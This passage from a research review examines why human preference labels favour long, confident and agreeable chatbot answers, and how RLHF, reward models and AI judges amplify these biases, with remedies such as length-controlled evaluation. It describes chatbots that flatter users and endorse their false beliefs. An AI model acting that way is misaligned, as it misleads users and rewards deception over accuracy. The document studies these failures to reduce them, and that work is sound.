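| More arguments seem better | Weaker for poor or repeated points | Weaker for poor points | Weaker if the long answers were often wrong |
| People enjoy agreement | Little change | Little change on personal matters | Little change where no fact is at stake |
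| The rater's opinion serves as evidence | Weaker if raters use the time to check | Fewer mistaken opinions to agree with | Weaker when raters learn they were wrong |
| Preferences form on the spot | More consistent choices if raters have something to go on | More consistent choices | More consistent choices on factual questions |
| Strain increases the appeal of comfort | Weaker with rest and less distressing work | Little change | Little change |

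Expertise is the only one of these changes with much evidence from chatbot raters, and it has affected how they treat errors more than how they treat length. Wu and Aji's experts rejected answers with major errors far more often than crowdworkers did but liked length about as much, and MultiPref's experts shared most of the crowdworkers' preference for verbose answers. If people favoured length only because they could not judge the content, experts should have shown a much weaker preference for it. Experts may instead value the extra detail, or use length as a shortcut when both answers look sound.

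Clearer criteria may reduce rater bias more than expertise does. When OpenAI told labelers to judge each book summary relative to its length, length had no significant effect on their ratings. This fits the view that vague instructions allow the bias, since a rater asked only which summary is "better" doesn't know whether to reward brevity. An instruction about confident tone would be harder to follow, because a rater told to ignore unjustified confidence must first work out whether the confidence is justified.

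## Differences between countries and between individual raters

If the biases come from habits that most people share, they should appear in raters of many nationalities and in most raters within each country. An average isn't enough to establish this. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, every rater could slightly prefer length, or a majority could strongly prefer it while a minority prefers brevity.

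### Average preferences across 52 countries

PRISM has the widest range of nationalities of the main datasets. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited its participants back for *PRISM-X* (2026), and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each compared four chatbots based on Meta's Llama models without knowing which was which.

Each extra 100 characters in a chatbot's first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, so a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would have a 61% chance of being chosen. The replies averaged 262 to 355 characters, depending on the chatbot, so 100 characters was a large difference.

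An AI judge also scored the chatbots' replies in each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. With length held equal, participants' ratings rose by 2.3 points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy and by 4.9 for each point of specificity. Taking clear positions instead of hedging had no effect on ratings, and raised the odds of being ranked first by only 7% per point. The sycophancy result may partly reflect people who were enjoying a conversation drawing out flattery, since the chatbots became more sycophantic in their next reply when users were more flattering.

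These results show that preferences for length and sycophancy persist in a mixed group, but not that raters in every country share them. The returning participants averaged about ten per country. In the original study, 600 of the 1,500 participants came from the UK and US samples, and the other 900 were spread over 33 country-specific studies. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 99% of PRISM's comparisons are in English.

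There is some evidence that raters' preferences differ by region. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used an AI system to summarise the choices of two groups of PRISM participants, each born in a different region, as short lists of principles. Each group's list helped an AI judge predict that group's choices but worked poorly for the other group. However, the researchers picked these groups because they already knew that the groups had unusual opinions of particular models, so two typical regions may differ less.

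### Style and values in Community Alignment

Community Alignment has enough choices per annotator to compare individuals. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate coefficient for each feature of an answer, and assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve across annotators. The average measures the typical preference for a feature, and the standard deviation measures how much annotators differ.

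An average of −0.37 in the table means that an answer scoring one standard deviation higher on the feature has about 31% lower odds of being chosen. Movva and colleagues report the 18% in the first row, and the other shares follow from the same bell-curve assumption.

| The answer… | Average effect | Standard deviation between annotators | Annotators with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
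| drafts text as plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| gives direct, practical suggestions without turning to ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| emphasises environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| focuses on emotions, empathy and well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

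Almost everyone liked direct, practical suggestions, but nearly a fifth of annotators went against the majority on lists. The 40% in the last row makes disagreement over emotional language look larger than it was, because the effect was close to zero for nearly everyone. This finding is about a focus on feelings, which is different from telling users that they are right.

The preference for lists differed significantly by age, education and gender, but not by country. Most of the features that differed by country concerned content, such as sustainability, technology and respect for authority. The exception was whether drafted text should follow an outline or template. The feature closest to hedging was making an answer depend on the user's circumstances, and the preference for it did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The test was strict, so it could have missed modest differences.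 Movva and colleagues also used only English prompts, even for annotators in France, Italy, Brazil and India.

Disagreement about values is easier to find. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants read answers in their own languages that were written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. Some of this spread may be chance, since each person saw only about 14 prompts on the two main value dimensions. The survey shows that people within a single country want chatbots to express different values, but it did not test whether they want different lengths or tones.

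Movva and colleagues held length equal, so their results don't show how much preferences for length vary between people either. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) contains only hints of this variation. A language model described individual PRISM participants based on their choices. It described one as preferring concise answers to elaborate ones, another as preferring longer answers, and a third as liking both concise answers and detailed explanations. At least one description was based on just four choices, too few to distinguish a preference from chance.

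### The missing test across languages

No published study appears to have compared how raters in different countries or languages choose between the same pairs of answers when the two answers differ only in length or confidence. The closest evidence on length comes from PARIKSHA, a multilingual evaluation in which people slightly preferred longer answers, but those answers also differed in content.

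Comparing existing datasets in different languages would not fill the gap, because chatbots write differently in each. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude's answers to equivalent prompts averaged 266 words in French and 205 in German, and 75% of the French answers used lists, compared with 64% of the German ones. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that four of seven models explicitly refuted factual errors less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. If raters in two languages seemed to differ in their preference for length or agreement, the cause might be differences in the answers they were shown.

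Translating a fixed set of pairs would help compare length bias between countries, but the translation may not preserve confident tone. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) found that people from different cultures disagree about how strong "quite" is and draw different conclusions from a speaker's decision to use it. Groups of raters may therefore disagree about whether a phrase is a hedge or adds emphasis.

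### How often people disagree with themselves

Two raters with the same tastes can still choose differently, because people are inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this inconsistency in a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

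A simple calculation shows what this implies for disagreement between people. Suppose that a rater picks the answer they really prefer with probability q, independently each time. They will make the same choice twice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 68% when q is 80%. Two people with identical tastes would then also agree only 68% of the time and appear to disagree about nearly a third of pairs.

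With 75 comparisons, the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and probably more because only ten people made them. Participants could also answer "about the same", so in some of the 24 mismatches they may have lost a preference rather than reversed it.

PRISM-X suggests a similar amount of noise even within one sitting. After each set of conversations, participants rated and ranked the four chatbots, and the highest-rated one was also ranked first 69% of the time. Their general preferences were more stable. When participants reread the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% made edits. However, agreeing with one's own earlier statement is easier than making the same choice again without a reminder.

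### Personal rankings on Chatbot Arena

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, found much larger differences between individuals. They ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 people, out of 13,383 users in a Chatbot Arena dataset, who had cast at least 25 votes. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

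| Method of ranking | Average correlation with the overall ranking | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 | 0.90 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.04 | −0.55 | 0.75 |

Under the Bradley-Terry method, the rankings of 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1 with the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, and suggest that Bradley-Terry may capture individual preferences that Elo smooths out.

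Sparse data could produce much of the same pattern. These users asked an average of 59 questions, so each of the 20 models would appear only about six times per user. If one model really wins 60% of its contests and another wins 50%, the weaker model will still win at least as many out of six as the stronger one about 47% of the time. The Bradley-Terry method is especially unstable with so few votes, because a model that has never lost can receive an extremely high score. The figures of 0.43 and 0.04 also come from scoring the same votes in two ways, so at least one of them depends heavily on the scoring method. Simulating users who all share the overall preferences, with the same number of votes each, would show how low the correlation can fall by chance.

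There is some evidence of real differences between individual users. A model given only a user's topics and writing style predicted that user's Elo scores with 35% less error than assuming the average, and their Bradley-Terry scores with 12% less. But the researchers used the same 18 users to choose the design of their models and to test them, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users.

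Even a real difference in rankings may come from what people ask for rather than from their tastes. Someone who asks about programming and someone who asks for poems may find different models best even if both like long, confident answers.

### Looking for a few common dimensions

Researchers can separate shared tastes from personal ones by describing everyone's preferences with the same small set of features. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* treats each person's preferences as a weighted sum of such features, which allows a reward model to adapt quickly to someone new. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each weight into two parts:

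score for person u = Σₖ (wₖ + δᵤₖ) × fₖ

Here fₖ is how strongly the answer shows feature k, wₖ is the weight that everyone shares, and δᵤₖ is how much person u's weight differs from it. Setting every δ to zero leaves only the shared preferences. If people's tastes differ in important ways, this should make the predictions worse.

Adding personal weights for each rater to the weights shared by all raters made almost no difference to how well a model predicted their choices. The test used 200 Community Alignment annotators with at least 50 English pairs each. An existing reward model predicted 64% of their choices, and a new model with both shared and personal weights predicted 67%. Removing the personal weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The shared weights worked about as well for people whose choices were not used to fit them. Adjusting those weights to five of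 a new person's choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Eldagla and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from personal weights in PRISM.

The method can detect strong personal tastes. When it was tested on invented raters who often wanted opposite things, a rater's own weights predicted their choices about 40 points more accurately than another rater's weights did. The method could still have missed weaker tastes or tastes that the features do not capture, and the model failed to predict a third of choices.

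Two other studies also found that personalisation adds little. In PRISM-X, a chatbot tailored to each participant's earlier ratings scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than a shared chatbot trained on everyone's ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if participants kept to the same subjects and style as two years earlier, the shared chatbot may already have learned what suited them. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions slightly by learning whether each annotator liked lists, so annotators do disagree about lists, but this affects few choices.

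Shared preferences therefore seem to account for most of what these models can predict, but it is less clear what those preferences are. Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared weights with eleven named concepts, but changing which AI model wrote the examples of each concept altered the results by more than the effects they were trying to measure. Their work supports the idea that raters share preferences, but does not show that these are preferences for length, confidence or agreement.

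### Who becomes a rater

Raters may also agree because recruiters tend to find similar people. SEAL Showdown's voters are mostly well educated and fairly young, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. *PLURAL* (2026), a paper on a newer dataset about values in several countries, makes a similar criticism of PRISM.

PRISM's UK and US samples matched their national populations on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education. Community Alignment has subsets balanced on the same three traits, covering 2,215 of its 3,603 annotators. The YouGov survey also matched the population on education, but it measured values instead of style.

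Raters' education may affect how well reward models predict their preferences. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on different subsets of raters and tested them on raters left out of training. In the Community Alignment dataset, predictions were notably worse for annotators with no more than a secondary education. These annotators did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. However, almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which Zhang and colleagues ran to include more people with less education, so something else about that wave could explain the result. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models relied too heavily on length when judging unfamiliar pairs, but did not establish whether less-educated annotators cared less about length.

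Experience with chatbots is becoming harder to separate from nationality or education. Among returning PRISM participants, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19% in 2023 to 2% in 2025, while daily use rose from 5% to 32%. People who rarely go online are largely missing from all these datasets, so there is little evidence about which responses they would choose.

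## What pooling or switching datasets can remove

A developer whose labels favour long answers could add labels from other vendors, hoping the biases will average out, or switch to a different dataset. Pooling removes only the part of a bias that differs between datasets. Switching can remove more, but only if a less biased dataset exists and the developer can recognise it.

### Averaging over datasets

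Suppose that the raters in dataset i add bᵢ points to the Bradley-Terry score of a longer answer, beyond what the extra text is worth. This bias has two parts:

bᵢ = m + dᵢ

The shared component, m, is the same in every dataset. The deviation, dᵢ, belongs to one dataset. Deviations average zero, have variance v and are independent of one another. If a developer pools k datasets with equal weight, the deviations partly cancel but m does not shrink:

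expected squared bias = m² + v/k

The table uses illustrative numbers, m = 0.4 (a 60% win rate for the longer of two equally good answers) and v = 0.09.

| Datasets pooled | Expected squared bias | Square root (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.41 |
| Any number | Never below 0.16 | Never below 0.40 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the original vendor would leave k at 1. Unequal weights also reduce the benefit. If a developer merged Stanford's 385,000 comparisons with MultiPref's 10,000, Stanford would supply 97% of the pairs, and the expected squared bias would be 0.246, compared with 0.205 with equal weights.

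Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for averages of reward models. As the number of reward models grows, a chatbot trained on their average score approaches one trained on their expected score. If the reward models share a bias, the expected score contains it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined them in groups of five. The groups outperformed single reward models, especially when the seeds had differed from the start of pretraining. But chatbots trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long, because all five reward models made the same mistake. Since these reward models had learned from the same labels, the experiment shows how a shared bias survives averaging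 but doesn't test whether separately collected datasets share one.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the loss as an effective number of judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four AI evaluators were worth about 1.5. Treating m² as shared variance in the example above gives ρ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, which makes ten datasets worth about 1.5 as well.

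### What comparisons between datasets cannot reveal

Differences between datasets help a developer estimate v but not m. Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent result for judges. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, so the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

Ten datasets in which the longer answer wins 60% of the time would look the same whether length added 0.4 points of real value or none. A developer needs evidence about quality from outside the datasets, such as checked facts, to tell these two cases apart.

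If a developer uses one AI judge to measure quality in every dataset, the judge's mistakes will look like a bias common to all the raters. Afrin and Shihab show that two quality measures with unrelated errors would solve this problem, but such measures are hard to find. Their two AI quality judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where raters' tastes matter most.

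### Choosing a different dataset

Changing vendor without measuring anything leaves the expected squared bias at 0.25, because the new dataset is another random draw. Switching helps if the developer measures the bias of several datasets and chooses the one closest to zero. If the deviations in the example follow a bell curve, about 9% of datasets would favour shorter answers, and a developer who measured ten datasets would have a 69% chance of finding at least one within 0.1 points of zero. Using that dataset alone would give a squared bias of at most 0.01, compared with 0.169 from pooling all ten.

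This assumes perfect measurement. If the measurement error also has a variance of 0.09, a dataset with a measured bias of zero has an average true bias of 0.2, because half of its apparent advantage is luck. Developers should therefore test the chosen dataset again on new pairs.

Opposite biases in two datasets can also cancel. Biases of +0.4 and −0.2 average +0.1 in an equal mixture, and zero if the second dataset gets twice the weight. However, a model trained on a mixture that averages zero may still be biased. If one dataset contains medical questions and the other contains requests for jokes, a reward model can learn to favour long answers in medicine and short ones in humour. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in a mixture may cancel out or change a model in unexpected ways, since standard RLHF does not model disagreements between raters.

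### Length, confident tone and agreement

Length bias looks mostly shared across datasets. The win rates for longer answers in five datasets (two summary datasets, WebGPT, Stack Exchange and AlpacaFarm) correspond to an average lead of about 0.36 points, with a variance of about 0.02 across datasets. If these were five independent estimates of bias, pooling them would lower the expected squared bias by only about a tenth. This calculation is rough because the estimates are not fully independent and include any real value the extra text added.

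Human-155k, a large pool of human preference pairs, also leans toward longer answers. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the chosen answer was the shorter one in only 40.3% of the pool's pairs. The figure was almost the same, 39.9%, in a random tenth of the pool, but 80.6% in the tenth that a selection method called TracIn rated most useful for a target task. Selecting examples can therefore reverse a dataset's length preference even if the raters stay the same. The researchers did not test whether models trained on the selected pairs relied less on length.

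Switching between existing datasets could reduce the length preference without removing it. The more verbose answer won 68% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in Chatbot Arena, so switching from MultiPref to Arena would cut its lead from about 0.75 to 0.32 in log-odds. Some of the difference between the datasets comes from the answers rather than the raters. No general-purpose dataset is known to favour short answers consistently, so there is no obvious one to mix in to cancel the remaining preference.

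For confident tone, Findeis and colleagues measured win rates of 61% to 64% in three datasets. These correspond to leads of 0.45 to 0.58 points, with a variance of only about 0.004, so neither pooling these datasets nor switching between them would reduce the bias much. Relying on one AI judge may have made the datasets look more alike than they are. A developer worried about hedging might do better with Community Alignment, where the feature closest to hedging barely affected choices, though a single feature is weak evidence.

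Pooling or switching datasets could reduce the bias toward agreement the most, though the estimates for it are the least certain. Among pairs whose answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena but only 52% in Community Alignment. When an AI judge considered the user wrong, the agreeing answer won 64% of the time in Arena and 32% in MultiPref. Averaging the corresponding scores gives a win rate of 48%, so an equal mixture of these two datasets would nearly cancel the bias. But those figures come from few pairs, and the labels were not checked.

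A developer would also want to offset the preference for agreement only where the user is wrong. Adding a dataset that penalised all agreement could offset Arena's preference on average but teach a chatbot to dispute correct statements.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because a rater who holds a false belief will tend to choose the answer that shares it. Raters in HH-RLHF, Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment judged replies to their own messages. MultiPref's annotators judged replies to prompts from older collections, and MultiPref is where agreement with mistaken users fared worst. This fits the conjecture but does not test it, because the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, part of m comes from the common practice of having raters judge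 replies to their own prompts, and a new vendor that did the same would probably reproduce that part.

### How training enlarges a bias

A bias in the labels differs in size from the resulting change in a chatbot. Shapira and colleagues connect the two for agreement with a user's false belief. The optimisation strength, β, is the inverse of the weight on RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a weaker penalty means a larger β. The ideal balance between reward and this penalty multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

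When β is small, the change in how often the model agrees is approximately

β × Cov(agreement, reward)

The covariance describes the starting model's answers and is positive if agreeing answers tend to earn more reward. Since each answer either agrees or does not, the covariance reduces to

p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of other answers)

where p is the share of answers that agree before training.

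Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user and these score 0.5 points higher than the rest, which corresponds to a 62% win rate. Under the approximation, an optimisation strength of 2 raises the share of agreeing answers by 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 percentage points, to 51%. The exact calculation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. With all else equal, this raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.16 and the share to about 54%.

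In the illustrative table, pooling ten datasets lowers the typical bias from 0.50 to 0.41 points. If agreement earned 0.41 points, the same training would raise agreement from 30% to about 49%, instead of 54%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement or correction, using trivia and other factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot draft several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. Increasing the number of drafts led to more agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and to more corrections on the rest. Optimisation therefore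 amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model favours, which on most of these prompts was the correction.

### Where the calculation fails

The 54% figure assumes that every agreeing answer earns exactly 0.5 points more than every answer that doesn't agree. Real answers also differ in accuracy, length and tone. Strong optimisation gives extra weight to the few answers with very high scores, so an average can be misleading.

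Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers have a 62% chance of beating a correction, while the other 10% are so gushing or dangerous that they have a 0.5% chance. Agreeing answers win 56% of comparisons overall, but their mean reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because a 0.5% chance of winning implies a reward more than five points below a correction's. Very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. But at a strength of 2, agreement would rise from 30% to about 51%, because training would nearly eliminate the terrible answers and make the other agreeing answers more common.

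The theory also assumes that the reward model learns the raters' average preferences perfectly. Singhal and colleagues found reward models that relied on length much more than the labels seemed to justify, so the reward for a trait can be larger than a win rate implies. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters favour agreement on average, but even the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are higher for correction.

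Training may not reach the ideal solution either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared common training methods with the theoretical limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Three widely used methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) gained substantially less reward than the limit for the same distance from the starting model. Best-of-N came close to the limit but needed almost 10,000 drafts per prompt at the largest distance.

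Changing one trait can change others. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, the chatbot's answers became shorter but overconfident. Switching to a dataset with less length bias could have a similar side effect, so developers may want to measure length, confident tone and agreement after the switch.

### What a common bias means for several developers

If several companies collect their own labels and all the datasets favour agreement, training can push all their chatbots toward agreement, even if the companies share no data. The size of the push can still differ greatly, as the table shows for a reward advantage of 0.5 points, again with all else equal.

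| Agreement before training | Optimisation strength | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 41% |
| 30% | 2 | 54% |
| 30% | 4 | 76% |
| 5% | 2 | 13% |

The starting model matters as much as the strength. One that almost always corrects the user gives training few agreeing answers to reinforce.

Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward while keeping the penalty fixed has the same effect as doubling the optimisation strength. Two companies that use the same penalty and identical rankings of answers could therefore end up with different chatbots if their rewards differ in scale.

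Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't affect which draft it selects. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, a model that agreed in 30% of its drafts would give an agreeing answer 76% of the time when the best of four drafts was selected (1 − 0.7⁴). In practice, other differences between the drafts would often outweigh such a small advantage.

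Findeis and colleagues compared models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released over about a year. The three companies' models came to compliment users to a similar degree, but still differed noticeably in their use of bold and italics. A common bias among raters could have contributed to the convergence on compliments, but so could imitation between companies or a shared reaction to public complaints about flattery. Comparing finished models cannot separate these causes.

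## Trials of remedies in data collection and training

A developer who cannot avoid a bias by switching vendors can change how people rate, replace human raters with an AI judge, or correct the bias during training. Researchers have tested corrections in training much more often than changes in data collection. No published trial appears to have measured preferences for length, confident tone and agreement before and after a change in how people rate, so the evidence on collection comes mostly from studies designed to answer other questions.

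### Instructions and separate scores

The clearest success with instructions is still OpenAI's project on book summaries, where length had no significant effect once labelers judged each summary relative to its length. Broader guidance is harder to evaluate. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), researchers told annotators to focus on the substance of answers and to explain their choices in writing. They then used a language model to search the explanations for 24 other factors that might have influenced those choices. Style came up in 5.9% of explanations and factors related to sycophancy in 1.4%, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness.

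The researchers took this as a sign that the guidance worked, but they had no comparison group that didn't receive it. The explanations also show only what annotators believed or thought they should say. An annotator swayed by length may sincerely write that the longer answer was more complete.

Another option is to have raters score correctness separately from style. Hosking and colleagues found that when people were asked to check for specific errors, their overall scores reflected those errors more closely. A checklist can draw raters' attention to accuracy, but it can't help with errors they fail to notice. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers still missed major errors when they rated accuracy on its own.

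In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers score documents on some tasks and choose between two documents on others. The lawyers scored each document against a detailed rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts. The document designed to be better won 66.9% of the direct choices but had the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring a document took a median of 4.7 minutes, and choosing between two took 1.9 minutes.

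The rubric seems to have made lawyers worse at recognising quality, but it also made them much less likely to choose the longer document, which was nearly always the better one. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and lawyers from the study made 300 further comparisons. Without the rubric, the better document had won 66.9% of the time. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounted for about 66% of that win rate's margin above 50%. Removing length's share would leave a win rate of about 56%, close to the result with the rubric.

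Much of the apparent accuracy of direct choices may therefore come from length. Favoring length isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer legal document may cover more of what the client needs. Yang and colleagues describe no similar test of the rubric scores. The study also doesn't show whether more time alone would help, because the lawyers who spent longer were also following the rubric.

### Help with checking facts

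Raters who can check a claim have less reason to judge it by its tone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested ways to help raters check claims. People recruited through Prolific judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. An AI system that searched the web for evidence was right 87.7% of the time.

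On the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, it was correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance. When people saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had found, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. When they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

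As raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A developer would need to keep testing an aid after introducing it.

Jain and colleagues measured accuracy on single sentences, so their trial does not show whether better-informed raters would stop favouring confident wording. Fact-checking could keep raters from choosing a confidently worded error, but it would not help when a rater prefers the firmer of two correct answers or wants to hear that they were right in an argument with a friend.

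### Balancing the pairs

Developers can also change which pairs go into the dataset. For example, if the longer answer won 58 of 100 pairs, dropping 16 of those 58 at random leaves 42 wins each way, and length alone no longer predicts the choice. However, in some of the discarded pairs, the longer answer will have won because it was more useful.

Balancing a dataset for agreement requires knowing when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested reweighting datasets on this basis but did not train a model on a rebalanced set. Zhang and colleagues found that deliberately varying the answers made it much easier for a chatbot to learn a chosen value, but they did not measure length, tone or unwarranted agreement.

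### Replacing people with an AI judge

An AI judge can apply the same written criteria to every pair at low cost, but it has biases too. GPT-4 Turbo favoured verbose answers as much as MultiPref's crowdworkers did, and the AI judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. Biases also vary between models. Hu and colleagues found that a small judge, Llama 3 8B, was much more likely to prefer an answer because someone had pasted it several times, while the larger Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4.

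The criteria can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested this with 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, chosen because an AI judge applying them was likely to favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that prioritised its opposite. The request did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric emphasising supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one emphasising social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

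The team then trained 40 copies of a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, each with a judge following one of the rubrics. The training prompts came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. After 1,000 steps, each copy answered the same 3,000-plus test messages designed to invite agreement.

| Judge's rubric | Answers with inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
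| Value played down (average of 20) | 36.93% |

Each of the 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement when emphasised than when played down. The gap averaged 2.95 percentage points and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and was still growing when training ended.

These results show that training with a kind-sounding rubric can make a chatbot agree when it shouldn't. They do not show how often this happens in practice, because the team searched for values likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The comparison with the neutral judge suggests that playing down supportive values is a weak remedy, since it reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point. A rubric that explicitly rewards correcting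 mistaken users might do more, but the experiment did not test one.

### Correcting an evaluation for length

An early statistical correction applied to a test of finished chatbots. AlpacaEval gives a chatbot 805 instructions and has a GPT-4 judge compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted this regression to the judge's choices:

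P(chatbot's answer preferred) = σ((θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

The first term is the difference in quality between the chatbot m and the baseline b. In the second, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length matters. The tanh function flattens for large values, so an answer 2,000 words longer gets little more credit than one 1,000 words longer. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting d to zero removes the effect of length and gives the length-controlled win rate. Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes.

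To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked chatbots to be either concise or as detailed as possible. A chatbot's score on a good measure of quality should be about the same either way.

| Chatbot | Win rate | Concise answers | Ordinary answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview, the baseline) | Uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview, the baseline) | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
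| Mixtral 8x7B | Uncorrected | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction nearly eliminated the effect for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4. For Claude 2.1, it narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers only from 15 to 12 points. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful, but some may be bias that the correction didn't remove.

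The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's, up from 0.94. With 38 chatbots in common, chance could explain an increase of this size (p = 0.07). A close match with Arena also can't show that a ranking is free of length bias, because Arena's voters favour longer answers.

Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking after the correction, which suggests that some developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward length. A corrected test removes the incentive to favor longer answers when a developer chooses between finished chatbots, but it doesn't change the labels or the reward model used to train them.

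### Correcting the reward model for length

The simplest correction during training subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every extra token. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that a straight line fits the bias poorly. Their reward model's scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed per-token penalty strong enough for short answers would over-penalise long ones.

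Their method learns the shape of the bias in three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness and harmlessness choices in HH-RLHF.
2. They train a small network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone.
3. They continue training the reward model to predict raters' choices while making its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, so the network keeps learning whatever length bias remains.

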